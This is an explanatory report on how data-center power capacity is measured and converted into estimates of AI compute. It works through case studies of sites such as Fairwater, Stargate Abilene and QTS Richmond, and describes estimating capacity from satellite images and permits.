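# Growth of Data-Center Capacity and Its Use as a Proxy for AI Compute

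## What data-center capacity means and why AI forecasters use it

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. An AI data center does most of its computing on AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies use these sites to develop and train models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute with a public database of the largest sites, counts buildings as one AI data center if they run AI hardware, have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and are close together (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb).

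Owners and journalists usually give the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) of electrical power. People who forecast AI progress mostly want to know how much computing the site can do, but owners seldom publish that, so forecasters infer it from the power. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how much of the site's electricity reaches the chips.

### From the grid to the chip

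AI chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and networking parts. The servers are mounted in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Switches link the racks into a network because chips working on the same model have to exchange results constantly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack in 2025, the NVL72, held 72 GPUs on about half a square meter of floor and drew more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data center without AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much denser racks by 2027, when a single rack could have the peak power demand of 65 households, according to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

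A data center gets its electricity from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. A substation beside the buildings connects the site to the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the voltage then falls in stages while the current rises. A transformer lowers the medium-voltage supply to about 480 volts of alternating current. Next comes the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, whose batteries carry the load between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators, which usually burn diesel. Power supplies in the rack convert the alternating current to direct current at 48 volts, converters inside the server lower it to about 12 volts, and a regulator close to the chip delivers roughly 1 volt.

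Power is voltage times current, so a rack that draws 1 MW at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes, more than its copper can practically carry. The industry is therefore moving to 800 volts of direct current inside the rack, which cuts the current to 1,250 amperes.

Nearly all of the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and a chip that overheats loses performance. In modern AI data centers, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the building. The two common arrangements outside are air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration units with rows of fans, and chillers paired with cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. Both are large, and their size has to increase with the heat the computers produce, and so with the power they use.

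### Power, energy and two kinds of capacity

Watts measure power, the rate at which electricity is used, and watthours measure energy, the total used over time, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explains in *Measuring electricity*. A site that draws 100 MW uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour and, if it runs at that level all year, 876,000 MWh, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The two measures are easy to confuse because national statistics tend to be given as energy and company announcements as power. The IEA estimates that data centers of every kind used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW over the year's 8,760 hours.

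Capacity is the most power a site can draw, which is usually more than it draws on average. Epoch AI estimates that the large AI sites it tracks typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A 100 MW site averaging 70% of capacity uses about 613,000 MWh a year.

Data-center capacity can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the capacity available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) relates the two. It usually means facility energy divided by IT energy over a period such as a year, but for capacity figures the relevant measure is peak PUE, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Peak PUE is a little higher than the annual average because hot days require more cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*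 assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that run very large cloud data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. Google's average PUE across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025.

Operators differ in energy efficiency mostly because of cooling. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale data center and over 30% in less efficient enterprise data centers.

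Take a site with 100 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates, from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, that servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, and that all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. At full load the site then looks like this:

| Part of the load | Power |
| --- | --- |
| GPUs alone | 57 MW |
| Complete servers | 88 MW |
| All IT equipment | 100 MW |
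| Whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 120 MW |
| Whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 140 MW |

Computers that draw 100 MW can be in a data center rated at 120 MW or 140 MW, and at the higher figure the GPUs account for only about 40% of the power. Someone who mistakes the facility figure for IT power will overstate the computing inside by 20% or 40%, respectively.

The distinction between facility power and IT power also matters for comparisons over time. In January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had the highest power requirement of the ten leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives its requirement as about 13 MW for the whole facility. In November 2026, the largest site was the one Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power according to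 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At a peak PUE of 1.2, its facility power would be about 1,240 MW, nearly a hundred times Summit's. The single-site record has lately doubled about every ten months.

### AI compute and the H100-equivalent

AI compute here means the total computing capacity of AI chips, measured in peak operations per second. An operation is one addition or multiplication. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use fewer binary digits (bits) for each number. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

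Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a raw count of them is a poor measure of computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia GPU that was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second "with sparsity", a mode that skips some multiplications by zero. Most AI work cannot use that mode, so one H100e is half that figure, or 1.979×10^15 operations per second. A site's H100e is its total peak performance divided by this number. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the buildings operating in March 2026 at Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center whose chips Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had a total of 5.04×10^20 operations per second, or about 255,000 H100e.

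This is a theoretical maximum. Pilz and colleagues assumed that large training runs achieve 40% of peak on average. The unit also leaves out memory and network speed, which partly determine the share of peak achieved.

"Compute" also means the total number of operations used to train a particular model. A site's compute capacity is a rate, like power in megawatts, while the compute used in a training run is a total, like energy in megawatt-hours.

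### Why forecasters want to know compute

Compute capacity limits the size of a training run, the continuous computation that produces a model. In late 2026, the largest site by compute was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with about 1.1 million H100e. If the whole site worked on one model for 90 days at 40% of peak, it would perform about 7×10^27 operations. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that recent frontier training runs took around 10^26. Training runs have been well below the limit for years. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Companies also need their chips for experiments and for customers.

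Running a trained model also takes chips, so compute limits how many copies can work at once. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could field about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that models could do at the time. It divided the number of tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. Using similar reasoning, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute.

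Some forecasting models also make the speed of AI progress a function of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Since compute and task length have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too. This result depends on the contestable assumption that AI systems will not speed up their own development through better software alone.

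*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has an explicit equation for the pace at which capability F advances:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here K is installed compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is at the current level of capability. The exponent ε is set to 1/2, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Overestimating K by a factor of two therefore makes the predicted pace about 1.4 times too fast. Getting x wrong by the same factor matters just as much, though x gets far less attention than the size of data centers.

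### Why they start from power

The direct way to measure a site's compute would be to count its chips, but companies mostly don't disclose the type and number of their chips. Epoch AI lacks specific hardware details for most of the sites in its database. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and news for AI supercomputers, and estimated that they had found only 10–20% of existing capacity. Their data covered about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

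The United States has no standard, mandatory reporting even of the electricity that data centers use, so researchers have to estimate that use from limited data. As an example of the resulting uncertainty, *Information is Power* (2026), a policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation that supports such reporting, cites estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

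Outsiders can find evidence of a data center's power capacity. A company that wants hundreds of megawatts has to ask a utility for them or build its own power plant. Backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the permit documents, which are often public, list the generators' number and capacity. Substations and chillers stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that cooling equipment is hard to hide. Amazon's standard buildings are one exception, since they have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

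Still, megawatts are not compute. Colossus 2 had 9% less IT power than New Carlisle in late 2026 and 36% more compute (1,112,000 H100e against 818,000), largely because the two sites run different chips. Going from one quantity to the other takes several steps:

reported figure → IT power → chips → compute → share available for training

A forecaster first works out what a published megawatt figure refers to and converts it to the IT power the site can draw today. The forecaster then estimates which chips that power runs, and how many, and adds up their peak performance. For Abilene in March 2026, the facility power was 288 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 206 MW of IT power, or the 255,000 H100e above given the chips likely installed there. Errors multiply, so two estimates that are each too high by a factor of 1.4 make the result too high by a factor of almost 2. The last step, estimating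 how much of a site's compute one developer can use for training, has the least evidence behind it, because a single site can run many jobs for several users and the contracts that divide it up are often secret.

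## Reading a reported capacity figure

Before converting a published capacity figure into compute, a forecaster has to know what the figure counts. Five questions cover most of the differences between published figures:

1. Is it facility power or IT power? Epoch AI puts facility power 20–50% above IT power at the sites it covers.
2. Can the site draw the power today? If not, the buildings may still be under construction, or a company may only have leased the capacity, contracted for it or secured an option on it. Announcements often word an option as "up to".
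3. Does it cover one building, a campus, or a program of several campuses?
4. Does it count only AI computing, or also ordinary cloud servers and cryptocurrency mines?
5. What date does it apply to?

Figures easily lose these qualifications when people repeat them. Heffernan writes in *SpaceX*, citing Epoch AI's database, that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had 1,632 MW of IT power "live" in October 2026. But Epoch AI projects that capacity for 2028, and it is well above the database's figure for any site operating in November 2026. Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), a list that a private tracking company compiles from public records, gives 6,500 MW for the same campus, which is its power capacity at full build-out.

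### From announcement to operation

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial database of more than 5,000 sites, divides a data center's development into five stages. First, the developer assembles land and permits, which appear in county records. Second, crews break ground, and satellite images show the grading and foundations. Third, they put up the shell and fit it out with generators and cooling equipment, whose size indicates the design capacity. Fourth, the site is energized once substations and transformers can supply it. The site adds to AI compute only in the fifth stage, when the computers are installed and start to draw power.

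The first building at Stargate Abilene took about 16 months to go through these stages. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), crews began clearing land in May 2024, the first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025, and the building was fully operational in late September 2025.

A building can look finished long before it operates. Two buildings on a campus near Richmond, Virginia, looked complete in January 2024, but Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 2* (2026) counts them as operational only from February 2025, because the substation wasn't ready. Epoch AI itself has counted buildings as operational too early. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power on 17 April 2026, with four of eight buildings running. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the start of the other two to late May.

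The word "delivered" needs care for the same reason. A developer delivers a building by handing it over to the tenant, who may still have to install the computers. When the owner of the chips uses the word, as Oracle does about Abilene, it more likely means the chips are in place, and Epoch AI reads it that way.

A company can lease a building before anyone has cleared the land, and a developer can have power approved before it has a tenant. Preliminary agreements are even less certain. Two have been reported for Project Matador, a campus that the developer Fermi plans near Amarillo, Texas, but neither has resulted in any computers so far. In August 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to lease "up to" 650 MW there. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that the two companies missed the deadline for closing the deal and the agreement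 lapsed, leaving Fermi without a tenant. Fermi then announced 600 MW for an unnamed hyperscaler, which has agreed to pay $200 million in advance but hasn't signed a lease.

### Fayetteville: 859 MW or 636 MW

Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, south of Atlanta, began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Microsoft rents it from QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft declined to give the site's electricity use when it opened, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. In early November 2026 Cleanview listed it at 859 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) gives 636 MW of IT power, which is lower by 223 MW, about the size of a large data center.

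Cooling and electrical losses, different dates or a different set of buildings could each explain it. Cleanview publishes a figure for each building (173 MW, 260 MW, 158 MW and 268 MW), and Epoch AI dates its estimates by pairs of buildings, so the two can be compared piece by piece:

| Buildings | Cleanview | Epoch AI, IT power | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 433 MW | 321 MW | 1.35 |
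| 3 and 4 | 426 MW | 315 MW | 1.35 |
| All four | 859 MW | 636 MW | 1.35 |

Both totals cover the same four buildings and exclude the two more shells QTS is building on the campus, so scope doesn't explain the gap. Dates don't explain it either, since Epoch AI has counted all four buildings as operational since June 2026. In May, Epoch AI's total was still only 321 MW, and the ratio of 859 MW to that total would have been 2.7.

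The remaining explanation for the difference is overhead. Cleanview defines power capacity as the electricity a campus is built to draw from the grid, which is facility power. At Epoch AI's two default peak PUEs, 1.2 and 1.4, a site with 636 MW of IT power needs 763 or 890 MW in total, and Cleanview's 859 MW falls between them. The implied PUE of 1.35 is plausible for a building that a colocation developer put up for a hyperscaler. The agreement doesn't prove that either estimate is right, because both trackers use permits and satellite images and could share an error. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

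Epoch AI estimates 769,000 H100e at the site, or about 1,210 per megawatt of IT power. A forecaster who treated 859 MW as IT power would get 1.04 million H100e, about 270,000 more.

Cleanview's figure has also changed since. On 26 November, Cleanview's *Data centers in Georgia* (2026) listed the campus at 591 MW, exactly the sum of Buildings 1 to 3. Cleanview's page for Building 4 lists it as operating, so the total probably fell because the database changed, not the site. The new figure puts facility power below IT power, which is impossible for the same set of buildings. When that happens, the two sources must be counting different buildings or dates, or one of the estimates is wrong.

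### Why QTS Richmond ranks third on one list and Abilene on another

Cleanview's third-largest operating campus in the United States is QTS Richmond, in Henrico County, Virginia. Epoch AI's third-largest site is Stargate Abilene, which isn't in Cleanview's top ten at all. Putting the figures next to each other shows where to look for the cause:

| Site | Cleanview, operating power capacity | Epoch AI, operational IT power | Ratio |
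| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1,836 MW | 946 MW | 1.94 |
| New Carlisle | 1,101 MW | 1,037 MW | 1.06 |
| QTS Richmond | 921 MW | 562 MW | 1.64 |
| Fayetteville | 859 MW | 636 MW | 1.35 |
| Stargate Abilene | 300 MW | 824 MW | 0.36 |

The figures are from early November 2026, except for Epoch AI's Richmond estimates, which were last updated in June. Overhead accounts for ratios of roughly 1.2 to 1.5, so a ratio outside that range needs another explanation.

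Part of the explanation at Richmond is that the trackers draw the site's boundary differently. Cleanview treats the campus as one site with 16 buildings, while Epoch AI has three entries: *QTS Richmond 1* (2026) with 238 MW of IT power, Richmond 2 with 180 MW, and *QTS Richmond 3* (2026) with 144 MW. None of the three would rank near the top alone, and even their combined 562 MW would rank below Fayetteville.

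At a peak PUE of 1.4, the 562 MW would need about 787 MW of facility power, which leaves 134 MW of Cleanview's 921 MW unexplained. Timing probably accounts for most of the gap. Epoch AI expects two more buildings at Richmond 3 to start operating in early 2027, which would bring the three entries to 658 MW of IT power, or 921 MW of facility power at the same PUE. The exact match with Cleanview's figure must be partly luck, since Epoch AI would then have 15 buildings and Cleanview already has 16. Still, it suggests that Cleanview counts some buildings as operating that Epoch AI expects later. Cleanview notes that the newest building had passed its final inspection only two weeks earlier, and a building can pass inspection before any chips are running in it.

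Whether Richmond should count as one site depends on the purpose. Someone planning power lines needs the campus total, but estimating how much compute a single company has there requires knowing the tenants, which QTS doesn't disclose. Cleanview read 774 permits for addresses around the campus and found Meta's name on five buildings totaling about 250 MW and Microsoft's on four others, so no company has 921 MW there. Epoch AI's definition of a data center seems to allow a single entry because QTS runs all the buildings, but splitting the campus better shows what one AI developer could use.

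Abilene is missing from Cleanview's top ten because Cleanview's *Data centers in Texas* (2026) counts only 300 MW of the site's planned 1,200 MW as operating. Two buildings would draw about 300 MW, based on the 147 MW of facility power per building that Epoch AI chose after comparing six sources. The 300 MW figure was out of date. On 10 September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW.

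Epoch AI's 824 MW figure for Abilene exceeds the 618 MW that Oracle had confirmed because it includes the last two buildings, which Epoch AI estimated would be ready by early November. It based that date on Building 3, which started operating about seven months after it looked the way Building 8 looked in March. Oracle hadn't given a date for the two buildings, and on 20 November it described the campus as nearly complete, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Counting only the confirmed 618 MW would move Abilene from third place to fifth, behind Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio (676 MW) and Fayetteville.

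The other two ratios in the table have different causes. Colossus 2's ratio depends heavily on the date because the site was growing so fast. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate from 946 to 1,246 MW, which moved the site ahead of New Carlisle and lowered the ratio to 1.47. New Carlisle's ratio of 1.06 is too low to be explained by overhead alone, since Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon. Either Cleanview is counting fewer buildings or one of the estimates is inaccurate, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published totals.

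Cleanview's ranking also includes sites that do no AI work. Cleanview doesn't label campuses as AI or not, because most new ones can serve both AI and ordinary cloud computing. Riot Platforms' 700 MW site in Rockdale, Texas, fifth on the list, is a bitcoin mine. Its chips can't run AI models, so adding up the list to estimate AI compute would include 700 MW that contributes nothing.

### Stargate: announced and operating gigawatts

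Stargate is OpenAI's data-center program. It began in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion in 10 GW of capacity in the United States over four years, together with Oracle and SoftBank. The announcements since then contain large numbers that count different things:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 10 GW | Commitment over four years |
| July 2025 | over 5 GW | Capacity "under development": Abilene plus 4.5 GW with Oracle |
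| September 2025 | nearly 7 GW | Planned capacity, including projects with CoreWeave |
| April 2026 | over 9 GW | Facility power planned at seven US sites |
| April 2026 | 10 GW | Capacity under signed contracts |
| August 2026 | 10 GW | One campus leased from SB Energy |
| September 2026 | 0.6 GW | IT power delivered at Abilene |

The 2025 figures come from two OpenAI posts, one on the deal with Oracle and one on five new sites (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch AI estimated the total for the seven sites. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported the signed contracts. Deutscher (2026) reported the lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

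OpenAI originally aimed to reach 10 GW by 2029, and news of the contracts in April 2026 described the goal as met years early. OpenAI had met a target for signing contracts, but only one of the seven sites, Abilene, had any operating capacity that month. The second large site, in Shackelford County, Texas, still had none in July according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), and in late November Oracle expected to hand over the first racks there within weeks. If the 824 MW figure for Abilene is right, the share of contracted capacity operating at the end of 2026 was about 8% if the 10 GW refers to IT power, or about 12% if it refers to facility power.

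Public capacity figures aren't labeled as IT power or facility power. Developers have reported some sites in IT power and others in facility power, so a sum of the published figures mixes the two. Vantage, the developer of Shackelford, gives the site's capacity as 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI, which uses facility power for all seven sites, converts this to about 2 GW because the site will use a closed cooling loop in a hot climate.

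The name Stargate has also come to cover more projects. In 2025 OpenAI included its projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, which aren't among the seven sites, and by April 2026, as Bloomberg noted, the name had become a catchall for OpenAI's data-center plans. So the total can rise without any new construction. Capacity also moves between companies. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW, which Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) puts at 672 MW of IT power. A forecaster who added Microsoft's new plan to OpenAI's old one would count the same buildings twice.

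### Helios, and what "contracted" and "active" power mean

Galaxy, a digital-asset company that now also develops data centers, owns the Helios campus in Dickens County, Texas, and leases part of it to CoreWeave, which rents out computing on AI chips. Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026) sets out the numbers in Galaxy's filing for the third quarter of 2026. At least five figures could pass for the size of the campus:

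| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 133 MW | Critical IT power that Galaxy had delivered to CoreWeave by mid-2026 |
| 526 MW | Critical IT power in CoreWeave's lease |
| 800 MW | Gross power capacity for that lease |
| 1,630 MW | Power approved for the whole campus |
| over 3,600 MW | Power the campus could eventually reach |

The lease has three phases, with 133, 260 and 133 MW of critical IT power. Galaxy has delivered all of Phase I and expects to start handing over Phase II data halls in the second quarter of 2027. Rent for Phase III is due to start in 2028. A headline figure of 526 MW is correct for the whole lease, but only about a quarter of that capacity could have been running computers in 2026.

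The gross capacity of 800 MW is 1.52 times the critical IT power, more than the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for this kind of operator. Dividing 800 MW by 1.4 would give 571 MW of IT power, about 9% too much. Where a landlord publishes both figures, as Galaxy does, using their ratio is better than using a default.

Galaxy also reports 830 MW of approved power that it hasn't leased. That is the 1,630 MW minus the 800 MW of gross capacity, so it is also facility power. At the same ratio, it would support about 546 MW of computers. Adding the 830 MW directly to CoreWeave's 526 MW would mix facility power with power for computers.

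Cloud companies such as CoreWeave use similar terms for their own totals. Contracted power is what the company has secured through leases and power agreements, including power for buildings that don't exist yet. Active power is the part it has already received and its equipment can use. At Helios, CoreWeave has 526 MW of contracted power and at most 133 MW of active power. Only active power matters for today's compute, and even that figure can slightly overstate the compute when a company has received a data hall but hasn't finished installing the chips. Contracted power helps estimate what the company could have in two or three years if the landlords build on time.

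"Contracted" can also describe capacity that customers have agreed to buy. OpenAI's 10 GW is contracted in this sense, and the capacity belongs to other companies. The same megawatt can therefore appear as leased in a landlord's report, as contracted power in a cloud company's report, and as part of an AI developer's announced total.

SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in 2026, reports the number of its installed GPUs times their power draw. According to Heffernan, its quarterly filing gives this "nameplate compute draw" as 1.4 GW on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. The figure leaves out cooling and empty halls, so it is closer to compute than most company figures. But it doesn't measure SpaceX's own use, because Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which is more than 300 MW.

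### Requests to connect to the grid

The largest reported capacity figures come from developers' requests for electricity. A developer that wants grid power for a data center applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Grid operators use these applications to forecast demand. They include ERCOT in Texas and PJM, which operates in 13 states and the District of Columbia and serves Virginia's data-center cluster.

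A request for power usually gives the amount a planned data center might draw at full build-out, years ahead. Applying costs little compared with building, and the wait for a connection can be long, so developers have reason to apply early, before they have a tenant or financing. They also have reason to apply in several places for one project and build wherever they get power first. Each utility then has a request for the full amount, and a total across utilities counts the project several times. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers asking for 75 MW or more to disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state.

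Outsiders can't easily remove the duplicates. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* points out that data-center projects, unlike power plants, have no public queue to download, and that developers often hide behind holding companies. Meta has used one called Wildcat LLC.

Grid operators therefore reduce the load figures they receive. ERCOT publishes both the large loads that utilities report and its own adjusted version. In *AI for AI*, Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) model the Texas electricity market with data-center demand starting at 8 GW and growing by 6 GW a year, a compromise between the two versions. ERCOT's 2025 forecast was 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centers by 2031, while developers planned about 100 GW in Texas. Nationally, Cleanview (2026) counted 332 GW of planned capacity and 31 GW operating in June 2026.

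Even a discounted forecast covers facility power for every kind of data center, so it is more useful for judging strain on the grid than for estimating AI compute.

### Official statistics in Europe and China

Outside the United States, some governments collect data on capacity directly. The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report that figure every year, along with floor area, energy use and other data. Europe therefore has a legal definition of installed IT power, a quantity that forecasters elsewhere have to infer. But only the totals for each country and for the whole Union are public. These totals cover all computing, and operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have. Forecasters can use the totals to check national estimates of data-center power, but not to identify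 the largest AI sites.

China reports data-center capacity in standard racks, each equal to 2.5 kW of power regardless of the physical cabinet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 10.85 million standard racks in use in mid-2025, or about 27 GW. The unit converts easily to megawatts but doesn't show power density or purpose. A single Nvidia NVL72 rack, at more than 100 kW, counts as over 40 standard racks, about the same as 40 cabinets of ordinary web servers drawing 2.5 kW each.

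The ministry also reports computing capacity in exaFLOPS, or 10^18 floating-point operations per second. This figure needs no conversion from power, but its meaning depends on the number format, which news reports often leave out. Nvidia's H100 performs about 0.99×10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 0.067×10^15 with 32-bit numbers. So 100 exaFLOPS equals about 100,000 H100s if measured with 16-bit numbers, and about 1.5 million if measured with 32-bit numbers. Two Chinese totals are comparable only if they use the same format, and an apparent jump from one year to the next can come from a change of format alone. A total can also include thousands of small installations and older or idle chips, and it doesn't show how much of the capacity is in any one place.

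## Estimating a site's power from outside

When a site's owner publishes no capacity figure, or an outdated one, outsiders can estimate the site's power from the equipment around it, mainly the cooling units. Epoch AI finds a site, confirms that it is a data center, tracks its construction in repeated images and reads its permits. It then counts the cooling units and converts their capacity into megawatts.

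### Finding a site and recognizing it

Epoch AI usually gets its first leads from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article. Its analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park and found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

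According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, even very large data centers can look too generic to pick out in images without a known location. Satellite tracking therefore depends on someone having mentioned the site somewhere, and obscure sites, especially those under 100 MW, are easy to miss.

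The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Identifying equipment takes commercial images at 50 centimeters per pixel or better, and counting the small fans on a chiller takes about 30 centimeters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts buy few of them and fill the gaps with free ones.

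From above, a data center is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. If there are only trucks and loading areas around its edges, it probably is a warehouse. The equipment that gives a data center away looks like this:

| Equipment | Appearance from above | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling towers | Rows of fans several meters across | Some dry coolers look similar |
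| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Cheaper images don't show the fans |
| Backup generators | Thin boxes without fans, in a row beside the building | They may cover only part of the load |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and cables | It may be indoors, as is common in China, or serve a neighbor |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be somewhere else |

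No single item is conclusive. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, generators and a substation in combination.

### Dating construction from repeated images

Large sites open one building at a time, so a forecaster needs a series of images to estimate how much is running on a given date. Land clearing, foundations, steel and roofs are easy to date. The images don't show when the computers start running, so analysts infer that date from how long the building has looked finished.

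Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the first building at Google's Nebraska site began operating in April 2024, because by then the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment outside had looked complete for five. The third building still had a little construction work around it in mid-May 2026, so its estimated start of operation is the end of June. Buildings 4 and 5 are only cleared land. The estimate of January 2028 for Building 4 assumes that it will take one year and eight months from foundation to operation, the same as Building 3.

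Small visual clues help show whether a building is running. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that Building 1 at Stargate Abilene was running and Building 2 was not, partly because many cars were neatly parked at the first while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* classifies a building at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia as operational partly because of colored streaks on its cooling-tower fans. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a fan leaves these streaks only when it is spinning.

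Heat is more direct evidence. In August 2026, SynMax, a company that sells monitoring of energy and industrial sites, flew a thermal camera over Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Some sections of the cooling array were warm and others cool, which SynMax interprets as a partial load. Microsoft had announced two months earlier that the first building was fully operational, but that is compatible with a partial load, since sites usually draw less than their capacity. Most satellites that detect heat have had too coarse a resolution for this work, but one launched in March 2026 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to show useful detail.

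Repeated images can also be used to check company statements. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with images of the site. The foundations weren't fully laid on 3 April, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 as the date for an initial phase.

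### Reading permits

Permits contain numbers that can't be read from images, and the most useful is usually the air-quality permit for the backup generators. The permit for Google's Omaha site is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC. The draft *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environmental regulator (NDEE), lists 67 large emergency generators and 14 smaller ones for the first two buildings.

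The document gives each engine's fuel use, which the analyst has to convert to electrical output. At full load, the 81 engines burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW of heat. Large diesel generators turn roughly 35–40% of that into electricity, or 205–235 MW. Epoch AI estimates 158 MW of IT power for the two buildings, which is about 190 MW of facility power at its default ratio for Google. The generators could therefore power the whole site with a few units to spare, which is how operators have traditionally designed backup power.

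Nebraska's 2023 construction permit for the site allowed 176 of these generators, but the operating permit covers only 81 because NDEE left out those not yet installed. An estimate based on the construction permit alone would have overstated the running site's power by more than a factor of two.

Permits are most useful for predicting what will be built next. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment published a notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, that would allow 24 more cooling towers and 76 more large generators in Omaha. The first two buildings each have seven towers and about 40 generators. At that rate, the new towers are enough for three more buildings and the new generators for two, perhaps because the 2023 permit allowed some generators that had not yet been installed. Epoch AI projects two more buildings after the third, based on the cleared land.

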